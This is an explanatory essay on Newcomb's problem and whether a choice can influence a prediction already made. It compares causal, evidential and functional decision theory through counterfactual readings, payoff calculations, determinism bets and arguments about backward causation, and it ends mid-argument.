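# Whether your choice can affect a prediction already made about it

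## The question, the standard case and the terms

Decision theory is the study of how a rational person should choose when the results are uncertain. One of its long-running disputes concerns choices that someone else has already predicted. Suppose two boxes are on a table. One is open and holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds $1,000,000 if a speaker predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. You may take the closed box alone or take both. The speaker, who has almost always been right about such choices, tells you, "You will take only the closed box." You think it over and take only the closed box.

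Because the speaker is nearly always right, it is natural to think that if you had chosen both boxes, the speaker would have said "both" instead. If so, your choice seems to have some influence on words the speaker had finished saying before you chose.

Philosophers disagree about whether this thought is correct. Some think the choice causes the prediction, others think the two are logically related, and others think the choice has no effect on the prediction. The question is harder because the chooser usually does not know the mechanism, the process by which the prediction comes to match the choice. It could be a brain scan, long acquaintance with the chooser, or a good guess about people like the chooser.

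### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, the version that most of the literature discusses, the predictor writes down a prediction and fills the closed box accordingly. You then choose without being told the prediction. Taking only the closed box is called one-boxing, and taking both boxes is called two-boxing. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
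|---|---|---|
| You take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In the opening case you get a heard prediction, meaning one you learn before choosing. If you hear "only the closed box", you can work out that the million is there, much as if both boxes were transparent. In Newcomb's problem proper, the prediction is secret, so you know the predictor's record and the rule for filling the boxes but not what the closed box contains.

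The problem is named after William Newcomb, a Californian physicist. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal. Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then made it famous with his 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In it, he wrote that almost everyone finds the right choice obvious, but that people split almost evenly over which choice it is, and many on each side think the other is just being silly.

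A reader can avoid the difficulty too easily by exploiting gaps in the story. The statistician Neal (2026) closes most of them in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. His predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. It fills the boxes before you start deliberating, and nobody can change the contents afterwards. You have plenty of time to think, and you can abandon a view you held when you walked in. You care only about the money and play only once, so you have no reason to build a reputation as a one-boxer.

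Neal also gives an exact sense to "almost always right". Reliability, or R, is the probability that the prediction is correct, given either choice:

Pr(predictor foresaw one-boxing | you one-box) = Pr(predictor foresaw two-boxing | you two-box) = R

The words "given either choice" are necessary because a speaker can be right most of the time without any skill. Suppose 95 out of 100 people in a town take only the closed box, and a speaker tells everybody "you will take only the closed box". The speaker is right 95% of the time but wrong about every two-boxer. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected in 1975 that high overall accuracy leaves the problem underdescribed for this reason, and Neal answers by requiring the same R for one-boxers and two-boxers. So someone who knows only that a speaker has an excellent record does not know R.

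### The counterfactual argument

Set out in steps, the thought about the speaker's words runs like this:

(1) Had I chosen otherwise, the speaker would have said otherwise.

(2) So what the speaker said depends on my choice.

(3) So my choice causes what the speaker said.

(4) So I should choose as if I controlled what the speaker said.

For Newcomb's problem, "wrote down" replaces "said". Step (1) is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Step (2) turns it into a relation between two actual events, the choice and the prediction. Step (3) identifies that relation as causation, and step (4) moves from a claim about the world to advice. A critic can object at any of these steps. One can also reach (4) without (3) if some relation other than causation is a good enough reason to act.

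Much therefore turns on the word "depends" in step (2), which people use for several different relations.

### Kinds of dependence

Take a barometer and a storm. The needle falls in the afternoon and the storm arrives at night.

B depends *evidentially* on A if learning A changes how probable B is. The storm depends evidentially on the needle, because anyone who sees the needle fall should think a storm more likely.

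B depends *causally* on A if changing A by outside action would change B. The storm does not depend causally on the needle, because pushing the needle down with a finger would not change the weather.

The needle is still informative, because low air pressure both moves it and brings the storm. The low pressure is a *common cause*, an earlier state that produces both events. Once you know the pressure, you learn nothing more about the storm from the needle. This relation is known as screening off, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives its general form: if C is the cause, S the sign and E the effect, then P(E | C and S) = P(E | C).

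Finally, B depends *counterfactually* on A if B would have been different had A been different. It is unclear whether the storm would still have come if the needle had not fallen. One could argue that it would not, because the needle of a good barometer would have stayed up only if the pressure had stayed high, and with high pressure there would have been no storm. One could equally argue that it would, because the pressure was in fact low and a stuck needle would have changed nothing outside the instrument.

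A common cause is also the least contentious explanation of the two-box case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, your beliefs and desires lead to both your choice and the prediction. If that is the whole story, the prediction and your choice are related in roughly the same way as the storm and the falling barometer needle, although you, unlike the needle, have to decide what to do.

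### Two readings of "would"

The hesitation over the barometer comes from an ambiguity in "would", and philosophers usually illustrate it with an example from Frank Jackson's work of 1977. You are standing on the roof of a tall building. There is no net below, and you have no wish to die. Consider two sentences:

If you jumped, you would die.

If you jumped, there would be a net.

Each sounds true in the right conversation, yet according to the second you would survive. Gallow explains in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* that the two speakers hold different things fixed. The first holds fixed that there is no net and asks what would happen if you jumped. The second holds fixed your wish to live and asks what must have happened earlier for you to jump. The second reading is an instance of *backtracking*, which means supposing a different past as well as a different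 act.

Both readings are legitimate English, but Khoo argues in *Backtracking counterfactuals, revisited* that the non-backtracking reading is the default. If a friend steps back from the edge, you feel relief, and the relief makes sense because he would have died if he had jumped. A speaker who wants the other reading normally has to set it up, for example by first saying that the friend would have jumped only with a net in place.

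We can now apply this to step (1). The speaker said "only the closed box", and you took only the closed box. Suppose you had taken both. On the backtracking reading, we keep the speaker's skill fixed and imagine that you were going to take both boxes all along. The speaker would have noticed this and said "both", so step (1) is true. On the non-backtracking reading, at least if your choice has no influence on the past, we keep everything fixed up to the moment of choice, including what the speaker said, and change only what you do next. The speaker still said "only the closed box" but was wrong this time, so step (1) is false.

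So a person who asserts step (1) and a person who denies it may both be right, since they may be talking about different suppositions. The dispute is still not merely verbal, because anyone who has to choose must use one supposition or the other to work out what each option is worth, and with $1,000,000 at stake the two lead to different choices.

### The sums

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Everyone in the debate accepts the payoffs in the table, but they disagree about which probabilities to use as weights.

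Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had done. Its weights are conditional probabilities: how likely is each prediction, given that I do this? With R = 0.9 the results are:

One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing comes out ahead by $799,000. For any R, one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000 − R × $1,000,000. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, which means R must exceed 0.5005. At R = 0.6, which a shrewd acquaintance might conceivably manage, the figures are $600,000 and $401,000. Neal can discuss cases without fantastic technology because the predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance.

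Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its defenders observe that the closed box already holds the million or already does not, and that nothing you do now will alter this. They therefore use the same probability for both options. Call it p, the probability that the million is in the box:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

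Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. If p is 0.5, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing is worth $501,000. R does not appear in the comparison, so raising it from 0.9 to 0.999 would not change the $1,000 difference.

These two calculations correspond closely to the two readings of "would". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker proposed weighting each payoff by the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper later developed the proposal. Because the act does not cause the prediction, Stalnaker gave this conditional the same probability as the statement that the prediction was one-boxing, which gives two-boxing the higher expected payoff. A person who read the conditional as backtracking would presumably give it a probability of about 0.9, and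 would again value the closed box at $900,000.

A shorter argument for two-boxing needs no probabilities. In each column of the table, the bottom figure is $1,000 more than the top one, so you do better with both boxes whichever prediction the predictor made. Decision theorists call this reasoning dominance. It is powerful but can go badly wrong, as an example in the same encyclopedia article shows. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat passing as already settled, when studying makes it more likely. Two-boxers reply that their own case is different because the predictor has already made the prediction when the chooser decides. In saying this, they deny step (3). If the choice did cause the prediction, the dominance argument would be no better than the student's.

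### Which steps the four positions accept

Those who think the choice has no effect on the prediction, most of them causal decision theorists, take both boxes. They reject step (1), on the reading they consider relevant to choice, and reject (2) to (4) along with it. Those who think the choice causes the prediction accept all four steps and take one box. A third group accepts (1), (2) and (4) but rejects (3), because they think the prediction and the choice are related by *logical dependence*, meaning that both depend on the same computation and would both be different if its result were different. Evidential decision theorists don't need the first three steps. They follow the advice in (4) as far as taking one box, but only because one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there.

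The third position is probably the least familiar. Its best-known version is functional decision theory (FDT), the theory that you should choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is computed. *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, describes timeless decision theory, an earlier theory in the same family, in which the logical fact of what your decision algorithm outputs affects both the prediction and the choice. Someone who reasons this way prefers the algorithm to output "one box".

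People still disagree about Newcomb's problem, as they did when Nozick reported an even split. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* cover 1,785 philosophers surveyed in 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one, and 30.8% gave some other answer (a few endorsed more than one). The remaining 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. The 48 decision theorists in the survey were less divided, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% one. The general public may lean towards one box. When *Scientific American* asked its readers for their choices in 1974, 483 of the 652 who responded favoured one box, but readers who chose to write in are not a random sample of the public.

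The philosophers' figures also provide little evidence about the counterfactual argument, because the survey question was "one box or two boxes?" People would have answered "one box" whether they thought that the choice causes the prediction, thought that the link is logical or cared only about the evidence.

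## The view that the choice has no effect on the prediction

Causal decision theorists hold that your choice does not affect what the speaker said or what is in the closed box. They reject step (1) because they read "would" without backtracking. They think this is the right reading for someone making a choice, because that person needs to know what each act would bring about. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory is Causal Decision Theory* that all the theory's main founders except Brian Skyrms stated it explicitly in terms of counterfactuals.

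A scene in Adam Elga's short philosophical play *Newcomb University* (2020) shows why the view is attractive. A professor is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor. A week ago, a very reliable machine predicted whether she would fire. It left the visitor alone if it predicted that she would, and gave the visitor twenty equally painful shocks if it predicted that she would not. The professor reasons that if she fires, the visitor will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she refrains, almost certainly twenty. So she fires out of kindness. It is hard to disagree with the visitor's objection that one more shock cannot undo anything that happened last week.

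Elga pairs this scene with one that makes causal decision theory look bad. Another professor keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets that scan people's brains as they approach. If an outlet predicts a touch, it shocks those who touch it and gives a worse shock to those who don't. If it predicts no touch, it shocks no one and plays a pleasant melody to anyone who touches it. Touching is better whichever prediction the outlet has made, yet the only people who ever get shocked are those who touch. Elga thinks the two scenes have the same structure and that our intuitions are wrong about at least one of them. If he is right, neither scene can settle the matter, and causal decision theorists need a separate argument for their view.

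### The dominance argument

Their usual argument appeals to dominance. As the example of the student who decided not to study showed, dominance reasoning works only under a certain condition, which Spencer and Wells state precisely in *Why Take Both Boxes?*

Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who tells a moviegoer that he will smash her windshield, which would cost $1,000 to replace, unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or intact, she would rather have kept her $10, but she should obviously still pay. Suppose she refuses and comes back to broken glass. To find out what paying would have been worth, she should ask what would have happened if she had paid, rather than imagine herself $10 poorer with the glass still broken. She would have been $10 poorer with an intact windshield. Spencer and Wells call the value of the outcome that an option would produce its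 *actual value*.

Comparing two options within one column of a payoff table therefore gives their actual values only if the same column would have applied whichever option the agent chose. This holds when the agent knows that she has no causal influence over which column applies. If one option is better in every such column, it *causally dominates* the other. The argument for two-boxing is then:

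- It is irrational to choose an option that another option causally dominates.
- You have no causal influence over what is in the closed box, and both boxes pay $1,000 more whatever is in it.
- So it is irrational to take only the closed box.

On this view, the choice has no effect on the prediction even if the predictor is perfect. Some philosophers think that with a perfect predictor you are choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,000, so one-boxing is plainly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Howard Sobel's 1994 reply that a one-boxer is certain to get the million but would still have got $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

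Causal decision theorists also accept that one-boxers usually leave richer, but answer that the problem rewards irrational people. They can even agree that someone who expects to face the predictor should train herself to be a one-boxer, since the predictor would notice the result of the training. But they think taking only one box is a mistake once the predictor has filled them.

### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

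The dominance argument assumes that you know your choice has no influence on the box. David Lewis gave causal decision theory a form in 1981 that also covers people who are unsure what their acts influence. A *dependency hypothesis*, in his terms, states in full detail which of the things that matter to the agent her present acts influence causally, and in what way. She weighs each act over all these hypotheses:

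EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

Here K is a dependency hypothesis, U(K and A) is the value of doing A if K is true, and P(K) is the agent's credence (degree of belief) in K. P(K) is unconditional, whereas an evidential decision theorist would use P(K | A), the agent's credence in K given that she does A.

Lewis's version also avoids a technical problem in Stalnaker's proposal, which uses the probabilities of conditionals such as "if I flipped this coin, it would land heads". If the outcome of the flip is really a matter of chance, there may be no fact about how the coin would have landed, and the probabilities of the "heads" and "tails" conditionals may not add up to one.

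In Newcomb's problem, two dependency hypotheses matter to someone who rules out any influence on the past: K1, that the closed box holds $1,000,000 whatever they choose, and K2, that it is empty whatever they choose. If their credence in K1 is p, one-boxing has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has an expected value $1,000 higher.

Now suppose the chooser isn't quite sure that she has no influence. She gives some credence q to a further hypothesis, K3, that her choice itself settles what is in the box, so that it holds the million if she takes it alone and nothing if she takes both. The sums become:

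One box: (p + q) × $1,000,000

Both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is now better if q × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000, that is, if q is greater than 0.001. So under Lewis's formula, two-boxing is better only if the chooser is more than 99.9% sure that her choice has no such influence. Most people would be at least that sure about a speaker whose words they have already heard, but with these stakes a small doubt is enough to make one-boxing better.

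### The causal graph

Statisticians and computer scientists often express the same view with a graph in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. In the graph for the common-cause version of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the chooser's earlier state, meaning her character and brain before the prediction, to both the prediction and the choice. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of the closed box, and the contents and the choice each have an arrow to the payoff. No arrow runs from the choice to the prediction.

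An *intervention* sets one variable from outside. We represent an intervention on the choice by deleting every arrow into it, fixing its value and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged. The earlier state still produces the prediction but no longer produces the choice, so we can't infer anything about the prediction from the choice.

For example, suppose half of all people one-box and R is 0.9. Among people we observe one-boxing, the predictor expected one-boxing for 90%. If we instead picked people at random after the prediction and made them one-box without the predictor's knowledge, the predictor would have expected one-boxing for only 50%, the same as if we had made them two-box. Making them one-box doesn't change the prediction, just as pushing a barometer needle down with a finger doesn't change the weather. Evidential decision theorists use the 90% figure to evaluate one-boxing, while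 causal decision theorists use the 50% figure.

Arvid Sjölander, a biostatistician, gives the graph an exact form in Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. He writes an equation for each variable, in which the terms on the right cause the term on the left. Let A be 1 if you take both boxes and 0 if you take one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor foresaw two-boxing and 0 otherwise. With the usual sums of money, his equation for the payoff is:

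payoff := $1,000 × A + $1,000,000 × (1 − Y)

Sjölander leaves the choice A out of the equation for the prediction Y because he thinks a later act cannot affect an earlier prediction. The equation does include background factors such as age and education, as well as the decision theory the person follows, which might show in her eye movements or brain activity. So in his model the way a person reasons can influence the prediction, even though her choice cannot.

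Given correct beliefs about this model, someone who follows CDT takes both boxes. Someone who follows EDT takes one if the probability of Y = 1 is more than 0.001 higher among two-boxers than among one-boxers. (The figure is the small prize divided by the large one, and the condition amounts to the requirement that R exceed 0.5005.)

Sjölander then asks which theory a policymaker should teach if she wants people to do well on average. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. People do better on average with CDT if Δ is less than 0.001 and with EDT if it is greater. If Δ were 0.1, each person taught CDT would gain $1,000 from the open box but lose an average of $100,000 from the closed one. If the predictor used only age and education, Δ would be zero and CDT would do better, however accurate the predictor was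 in the existing population.

A two-boxer can accept all of this. Sjölander's measure concerns which theory people should learn, and they would have to learn it before the prediction. It doesn't give someone already facing the boxes a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

Determinism raises a more serious objection. Causal decision theorists hold the past and the laws of nature fixed because nobody can affect either. But if the laws are deterministic, the distant past and the laws together determine what you will do now. As Schwarz observes in *Decision-making under determinism*, we cannot then keep both fixed and still vary the choice.

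The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into a series of bets. Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory is False*, describes a case in which the theory recommends a bet that the agent is certain to lose over one that she is certain to win. The following payoffs, for someone who is certain that the laws are deterministic, have this effect:

| | The distant past determined that you would raise your hand | The distant past determined that you would keep it down |
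|---|---|---|
| You raise your hand | Win $1 | Lose $10 |
| You keep it down | Win $10 | Lose $1 |

A causal decision theorist keeps her hand down, because she has no causal influence over the distant past and keeping it down is $9 better in each column. But only two of the four outcomes can happen. If she keeps her hand down, the past determined that she would, and she loses $1. If she had raised it, the past would have determined that instead, and she would have won $1.

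She could accept the loss and say that the bet is only another Newcomb's problem, with the laws of nature in the predictor's place. Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, makes this reply harder to defend by adding a second bet. You are confident of D, a particular deterministic theory of the laws. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down, and you care only about being right. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand. Elga, who is drawn to causal decision theory, proves that no decision theory of a very general kind can both give this answer and recommend taking two boxes in every Newcomb's problem.

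The theories in question are "suppositional": they evaluate an act by supposing that you do it and then averaging over what is probable on that supposition. CDT and EDT both work this way, although they suppose differently. Let H be the proposition that the distant past was such that, if D is true, you raise your hand now. The Newcomb's problem in the proof pays $1,000,000 if H is true, plus $1,000 if you keep your hand down. Write P(up) for probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P(down) for probabilities on the supposition that you don't. The proof comes to this:

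- P(up) of D is no greater than P(up) of H, because if your hand goes up and D is true, H must be true.
- P(up) of H is no greater than P(down) of H. Otherwise, with a small enough bonus for keeping your hand down, the theory would recommend raising it, which is one-boxing.
- P(down) of H is no greater than P(down) of not-D, because if your hand stays down, H and D cannot both be true.
- So P(up) of D is no greater than P(down) of not-D.

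According to the last line, you are at least as likely to be right if you deny D as if you endorse it, even though you are confident that D is true. A causal decision theorist therefore has to give up one of the two verdicts or abandon suppositional theories.

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) replies that the proof uses a single set of credences for both bets, whereas a chooser's credences change as she makes up her mind. She illustrates this with a case by Gibbard and Harper. Death will come for you in either Damascus or Aleppo, whichever is listed in an appointment book written weeks ago, and the book reliably lists the city you will go to. You think there is a 60% chance that it lists Damascus, so Aleppo looks safer. But as you set out for Aleppo, you become more confident that the book lists Aleppo, and Damascus begins to look safer. In the two bets on the laws,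 your credences can likewise start out the same and then diverge. In the bet on D, you become confident that H is true as you move towards raising your hand, but in the Newcomb problem, you become confident that H is false as you move towards keeping it down.

Fusco also considers a critic who offers both bets at once, with both settled by whether you raise your hand. Adding the payoffs together creates a new decision problem, in which keeping your hand down dominates only if the Newcomb bonus is larger than the prize for being right about D. Otherwise, a causal decision theorist can raise their hand without inconsistency.

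Changing credences are probably not enough. If the past is causally independent of what you do, H is equally probable whether you suppose that you endorse D or that you deny it. The second line of the proof then holds for any credences, including those you have after deliberating, and the conclusion follows. Endorsing D could tie with denying it but could never be strictly better. To avoid this, a causal decision theorist seems to need a further claim about whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had acted otherwise. Fusco says that her approach isn't committed to either answer.

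*Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* attributes the problem to the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if you had acted differently in a deterministic world, and offers two ways to repair it. James Joyce replied in 2016, as Fusco reports, that if D is true you aren't really making a decision, because one of your options is impossible, and that you should therefore ignore the possibility that D is true when you choose. Ahmed argued in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) that the only way to avoid the problem commits causal decision theorists to incompatibilism, the view that nobody acts freely if determinism is true.

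These bets are a stronger objection to causal decision theory as a general theory than to its claim about the speaker. H and D together logically imply that you raise your hand, but a speaker's words don't imply that you will act on them, however good the speaker's record is. We can consistently suppose that the speaker says the same words and you choose differently. The difficulty returns only if we also hold fixed everything else that came before the choice, together with deterministic laws.

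### A predictor who sells boxes

Some objections don't depend on determinism. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two closed boxes at $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

The buyer cannot affect what is in the boxes, so under CDT he uses his unconditional credences. The seller left at most one box empty, so the buyer's credence that the first box contains money and his credence that the second does must add up to at least 1. So for at least one box, his credence is 0.5 or more. The expected contents of that box are at least 0.5 × $3 = $1.50, and he buys it because he expects to gain at least $0.50 after paying $1.

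But whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted it and left that box empty. The boxes he buys contain an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75. Each costs $1, so he loses an average of $0.25 per purchase. Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of offers over time that guarantees a loss to an agent who follows CDT.

The reply that the predictor rewards irrational people is less convincing here, because the buyer could have kept his dollar. Thinking harder about what he is likely to do won't help him either, since his two credences will still add up to at least 1. Tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would help, because he would then find $3 half the time, but the example rules this out by stipulating that the seller is right 75% of the time. A causal decision theorist can still insist that each purchase was reasonable given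 the buyer's credences at the time, but this is hard to defend if the buyer knows the seller's record and can work out his average loss in advance.

### Two-boxing without the dominance principle

Spencer and Wells accept that cases like this refute CDT as a fully general rule. They go further and reject the causal dominance principle, but still take both boxes.

Spencer and Wells's counterexample involves a white box and a black box, one of which contains $100 while the other is empty. You open a box by pressing the button of the same colour, with either hand, and you get a $5 bonus for using your right hand. A predictor has put the $100 in the box she expected you not to open. She scanned only half of your brain, so she correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses but 50% of left-handed ones. For either button, pressing it with the right hand causally dominates pressing it with the left,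 since it pays $5 more wherever the $100 is. But people who use their right hand average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, while people who use their left average 0.5 × $100 = $50. Spencer and Wells think it is rational to use the left hand.

A one-boxer will say that the same reasoning supports taking one box. Spencer and Wells see two differences. The first is that left-handers and right-handers choose in equally rich rooms, since everyone could have won $105. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers nearly always choose in a room with more than $1,000,000 and two-boxers in a room with only $1,000, so the difference in their winnings need not reflect how well they choose.

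The other difference, which they consider more important, is whether knowledge of what would pay best can guide the choice. Often we don't have this knowledge. Suppose one of three boxes certainly contains $9, and the other two contain $0 and $10, but you don't know which is which. One of the uncertain boxes would pay best, but it is still rational to take the $9. With the coloured boxes, any such knowledge would be unstable, because once you have decided to press the white button with your right hand, you should expect the $100 to be in the black box. In Newcomb's problem, you know that taking both boxes would pay more than taking one, and you still know it after deciding to take both, even though you now expect the closed box to be empty.

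Spencer and Wells therefore replace the dominance principle with a weaker one. You must choose an option if you know it would pay best and would still know this after deciding on it. This principle requires two-boxing but does not require using a particular hand. It also allows the buyer of the $3 boxes to keep his dollar, because if he decides on one box, the other looks better, and if he decides on neither, both look worth buying.

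Spencer and Wells's argument avoids the bets that refute the dominance principle, but they still assume you know that taking both boxes would pay more than taking one. They consider this uncontroversial, and it is uncontroversial on the non-backtracking reading of "would", which they explicitly adopt. But someone who thinks the speaker would have said something else if you had chosen differently has no reason to grant it.

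## The view that the choice does cause the prediction

Some philosophers would take only the closed box because they think the choice causes the prediction. This is consistent with causal decision theory, because the dominance argument for taking both boxes assumes that the choice does not affect what is in the closed box.

People who say that the choice causes the prediction can mean different things. They may mean that your act at the boxes brings about an earlier event. They may mean that a cause is any effective means to an end, so that one-boxing causes the million to be there if it is an effective way to get it. Or they may mean that you really decide before the prediction, and that this earlier decision causes the prediction in the ordinary way. An argument for one of these claims need not support the others.

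### Backward causation

Causes normally come before their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Backward Causation* (2001) describes backward causation as the idea that this order is "a mere contingent feature" and that an effect could come before its cause.

One argument for this view, often associated with the philosopher William Lane Craig, starts from a perfect predictor. If the prediction cannot fail to match your choice, then your choice seems to settle what the prediction was. But a perfect match does not establish which event caused the other, or whether either did. For example, two copies of a newspaper match because the same press printed both. The argument also would not apply to Nozick's original problem, where the predictor is only highly accurate.

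Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tries to show that the choice could influence the prediction in a world with ordinary physics. His predictors are "dwarfs", creatures small enough to measure the particles in a human body with extreme accuracy. The story's laws of nature are deterministic, and the dwarfs can calculate what a person will do over the next 24 hours, much as we calculate the paths of planets.

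Suppose that on your birthday you find two open boxes on the kitchen table. One holds a cheque for £1,000. The other looks empty but, according to a note, contains a cheque too small for you to see. Dwarfs wrote £1,000,000 on that cheque if they predicted you would leave the £1,000, and £0 otherwise. You have one minute to decide. Thousands of people have played before you, and only those who left the £1,000 received the million.

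The dwarfs need 24 hours and one minute to produce any effect a human could notice. They make their prediction 24 hours before your deadline, so a message about it would arrive a minute too late. You therefore cannot find out what is on the cheque and then do the opposite.

Schmidt accepts that nothing in this story travels into the past, and that the earlier arrangement of particles leads to both the prediction and the choice. But he argues that in a deterministic world the earlier state of the universe is a common cause of any two later events, so if having a common cause meant that one event could not cause another, nothing would cause anything.

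This reply is correct as far as it goes, but there are better tests for causation. When you strike a match and it lights, both events have a common cause in the earlier state of the universe, but the match would not have lit if someone had grabbed your hand in time. By contrast, the figure on the tiny cheque would have stayed the same if something the dwarfs could not foresee had made you take the £1,000 at the last moment.

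Schmidt argues mainly from how people in such a world would think and talk. He imagines tiny robots that kill a dwarf if they predict that the player will take the £1,000. A player who knows this takes the money anyway. Schmidt thinks a court would convict the player of murder, and that we normally hold people responsible for an event of this kind only if they caused it. He concludes that, for ordinary human purposes, the player caused a death that had already happened. A technician who programs the robots could describe the same events without backward causation, and Schmidt considers both descriptions legitimate.

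The court might not need to find that the player caused the death. It might punish him for being willing to let a dwarf die for £1,000, which is also what the robots detected. Schmidt says he is concerned only with the concept of causation people would find useful, not with "metaphysical causation". His story shows that a predictor like Newcomb's is compatible with classical physics, but not that a later event could produce an earlier one in any stronger sense.

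Chris Leong defends one-boxing without backward causation in *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation*. Suppose you took one box and want to know what would have happened if you had taken both. Only one course of events is real, so you have to construct the other. Leong thinks the natural way to do this is backtracking, which means changing earlier events as well as the final act, because changing only the final act gives you someone who was going to take one box until the last moment and then inexplicably took two.

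To construct this history, you reason backwards from the choice to the kind of person who would make it. But in the history itself, the person's character comes first and leads to both the prediction and the choice. In the same way, a detective reasons backwards from a footprint to the person who left it, without supposing that the footprint made the person walk there.

So one can accept step (1) of the counterfactual argument, "had I chosen otherwise, the speaker would have said otherwise", on the backtracking reading without a reason to accept step (3), that the choice causes what the speaker said. Leong's objection doesn't rule out backward causation, and he doesn't consider it necessarily absurd, but someone who believes in it needs other evidence. A speaker's excellent record is weak evidence, because ordinary explanations such as long acquaintance are usually far more plausible. Even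 so, backward causation could matter to a causal decision theorist, because under Lewis's formula even a small credence in it can favour one-boxing.

### Causes as means to an end

Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, starts from the idea that we want to know what causes what because we want to know how to get results, and builds this into the definition of causal dependence. B depends causally on A if an expert, judging the evidence from the position of someone deciding whether to do A, would think that doing A makes a difference to the probability of B.

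With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, this leads to one-boxing as follows:

- The million is 99% likely to be there if you one-box and 1% likely if you two-box.
- This difference remains when you consider the two acts as the person who has to choose between them.
- So, by Price's definition, the contents of the closed box depend causally on your choice.
- Causal decision theorists weight payoffs by probabilities that reflect causal influence. These are now 0.99 and 0.01, which makes one-boxing worth $990,000 and two-boxing worth $11,000.

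Price also rejects the claim that a one-boxer who won the million would have won $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. He says she would have won $1,000, and he means this as an ordinary causal statement, not a backtracking one.

The second step needs the most defence, because a similar argument seems to give absurd results elsewhere. Suppose that smoking is harmless but a gene causes both smoking and cancer. In Cavalcanti's version (*Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, 2009), 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get cancer. Cancer has a value of −100 and the pleasure of smoking a value of 1. Weighted by these percentages, smoking is worth −19 and not smoking −2. Yet giving up smoking cannot remove the gene, and Price agrees that it would be absurd to say it could.

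Price answers that these percentages are the wrong ones for a person who is still deciding. If we assigned people at random to smoke or not to smoke, the gene would be equally common in both groups, so we could no longer use a person's smoking to predict whether they had it. Price thinks you should regard your own act the same way while you deliberate. You cannot treat it as a sign of an earlier state that you could know about, because if you knew of that state, you could choose to act against it. Price therefore concludes that the gene does not depend causally on smoking, and agrees with causal decision theorists that you may as well smoke.

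We can apply the same test to the boxes by supposing that a coin toss determined how many boxes each person took. If the predictor were a seer who somehow knew how coins would land, one-boxers would still find the million. If the predictor relied on a brain scan or people's characters, one-boxers would find the million no more often than two-boxers, because neither method would predict a coin toss. Price says that reasonably believable predictors "will fail dismally" at predicting random choices, and that people who face them should take both boxes.

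Price's account therefore supports one-boxing in far fewer cases than one might expect. If the speaker in the opening case has simply known you for years, your choice does not cause the speaker's words even by his definition. To apply the account, one would need to know how accurately the speaker had predicted the choices of people who decided by tossing a coin, which an excellent overall record does not show.

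### Price's argument from chance

Price defends a definition of causation that allows an effect to come before its cause. He argues that David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, already let unusual evidence override the ordinary rules for chance. According to Lewis's Principal Principle, if you know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident that it will. Lewis made an exception for what he called inadmissible evidence, such as news of the result from a reliable crystal ball.

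Price imagines that God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. If you bet on heads and win, you get $100. If you bet on tails and win, you get $50. Satan, who is also telling the truth, adds that whenever you bet on this coin, it lands tails about 99% of the time. The expected values are:

| | Using the coin's chances | Using Satan's information |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

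Lewis thought it would be an obvious blunder to ignore information of this kind, so it seems that he should bet on tails.

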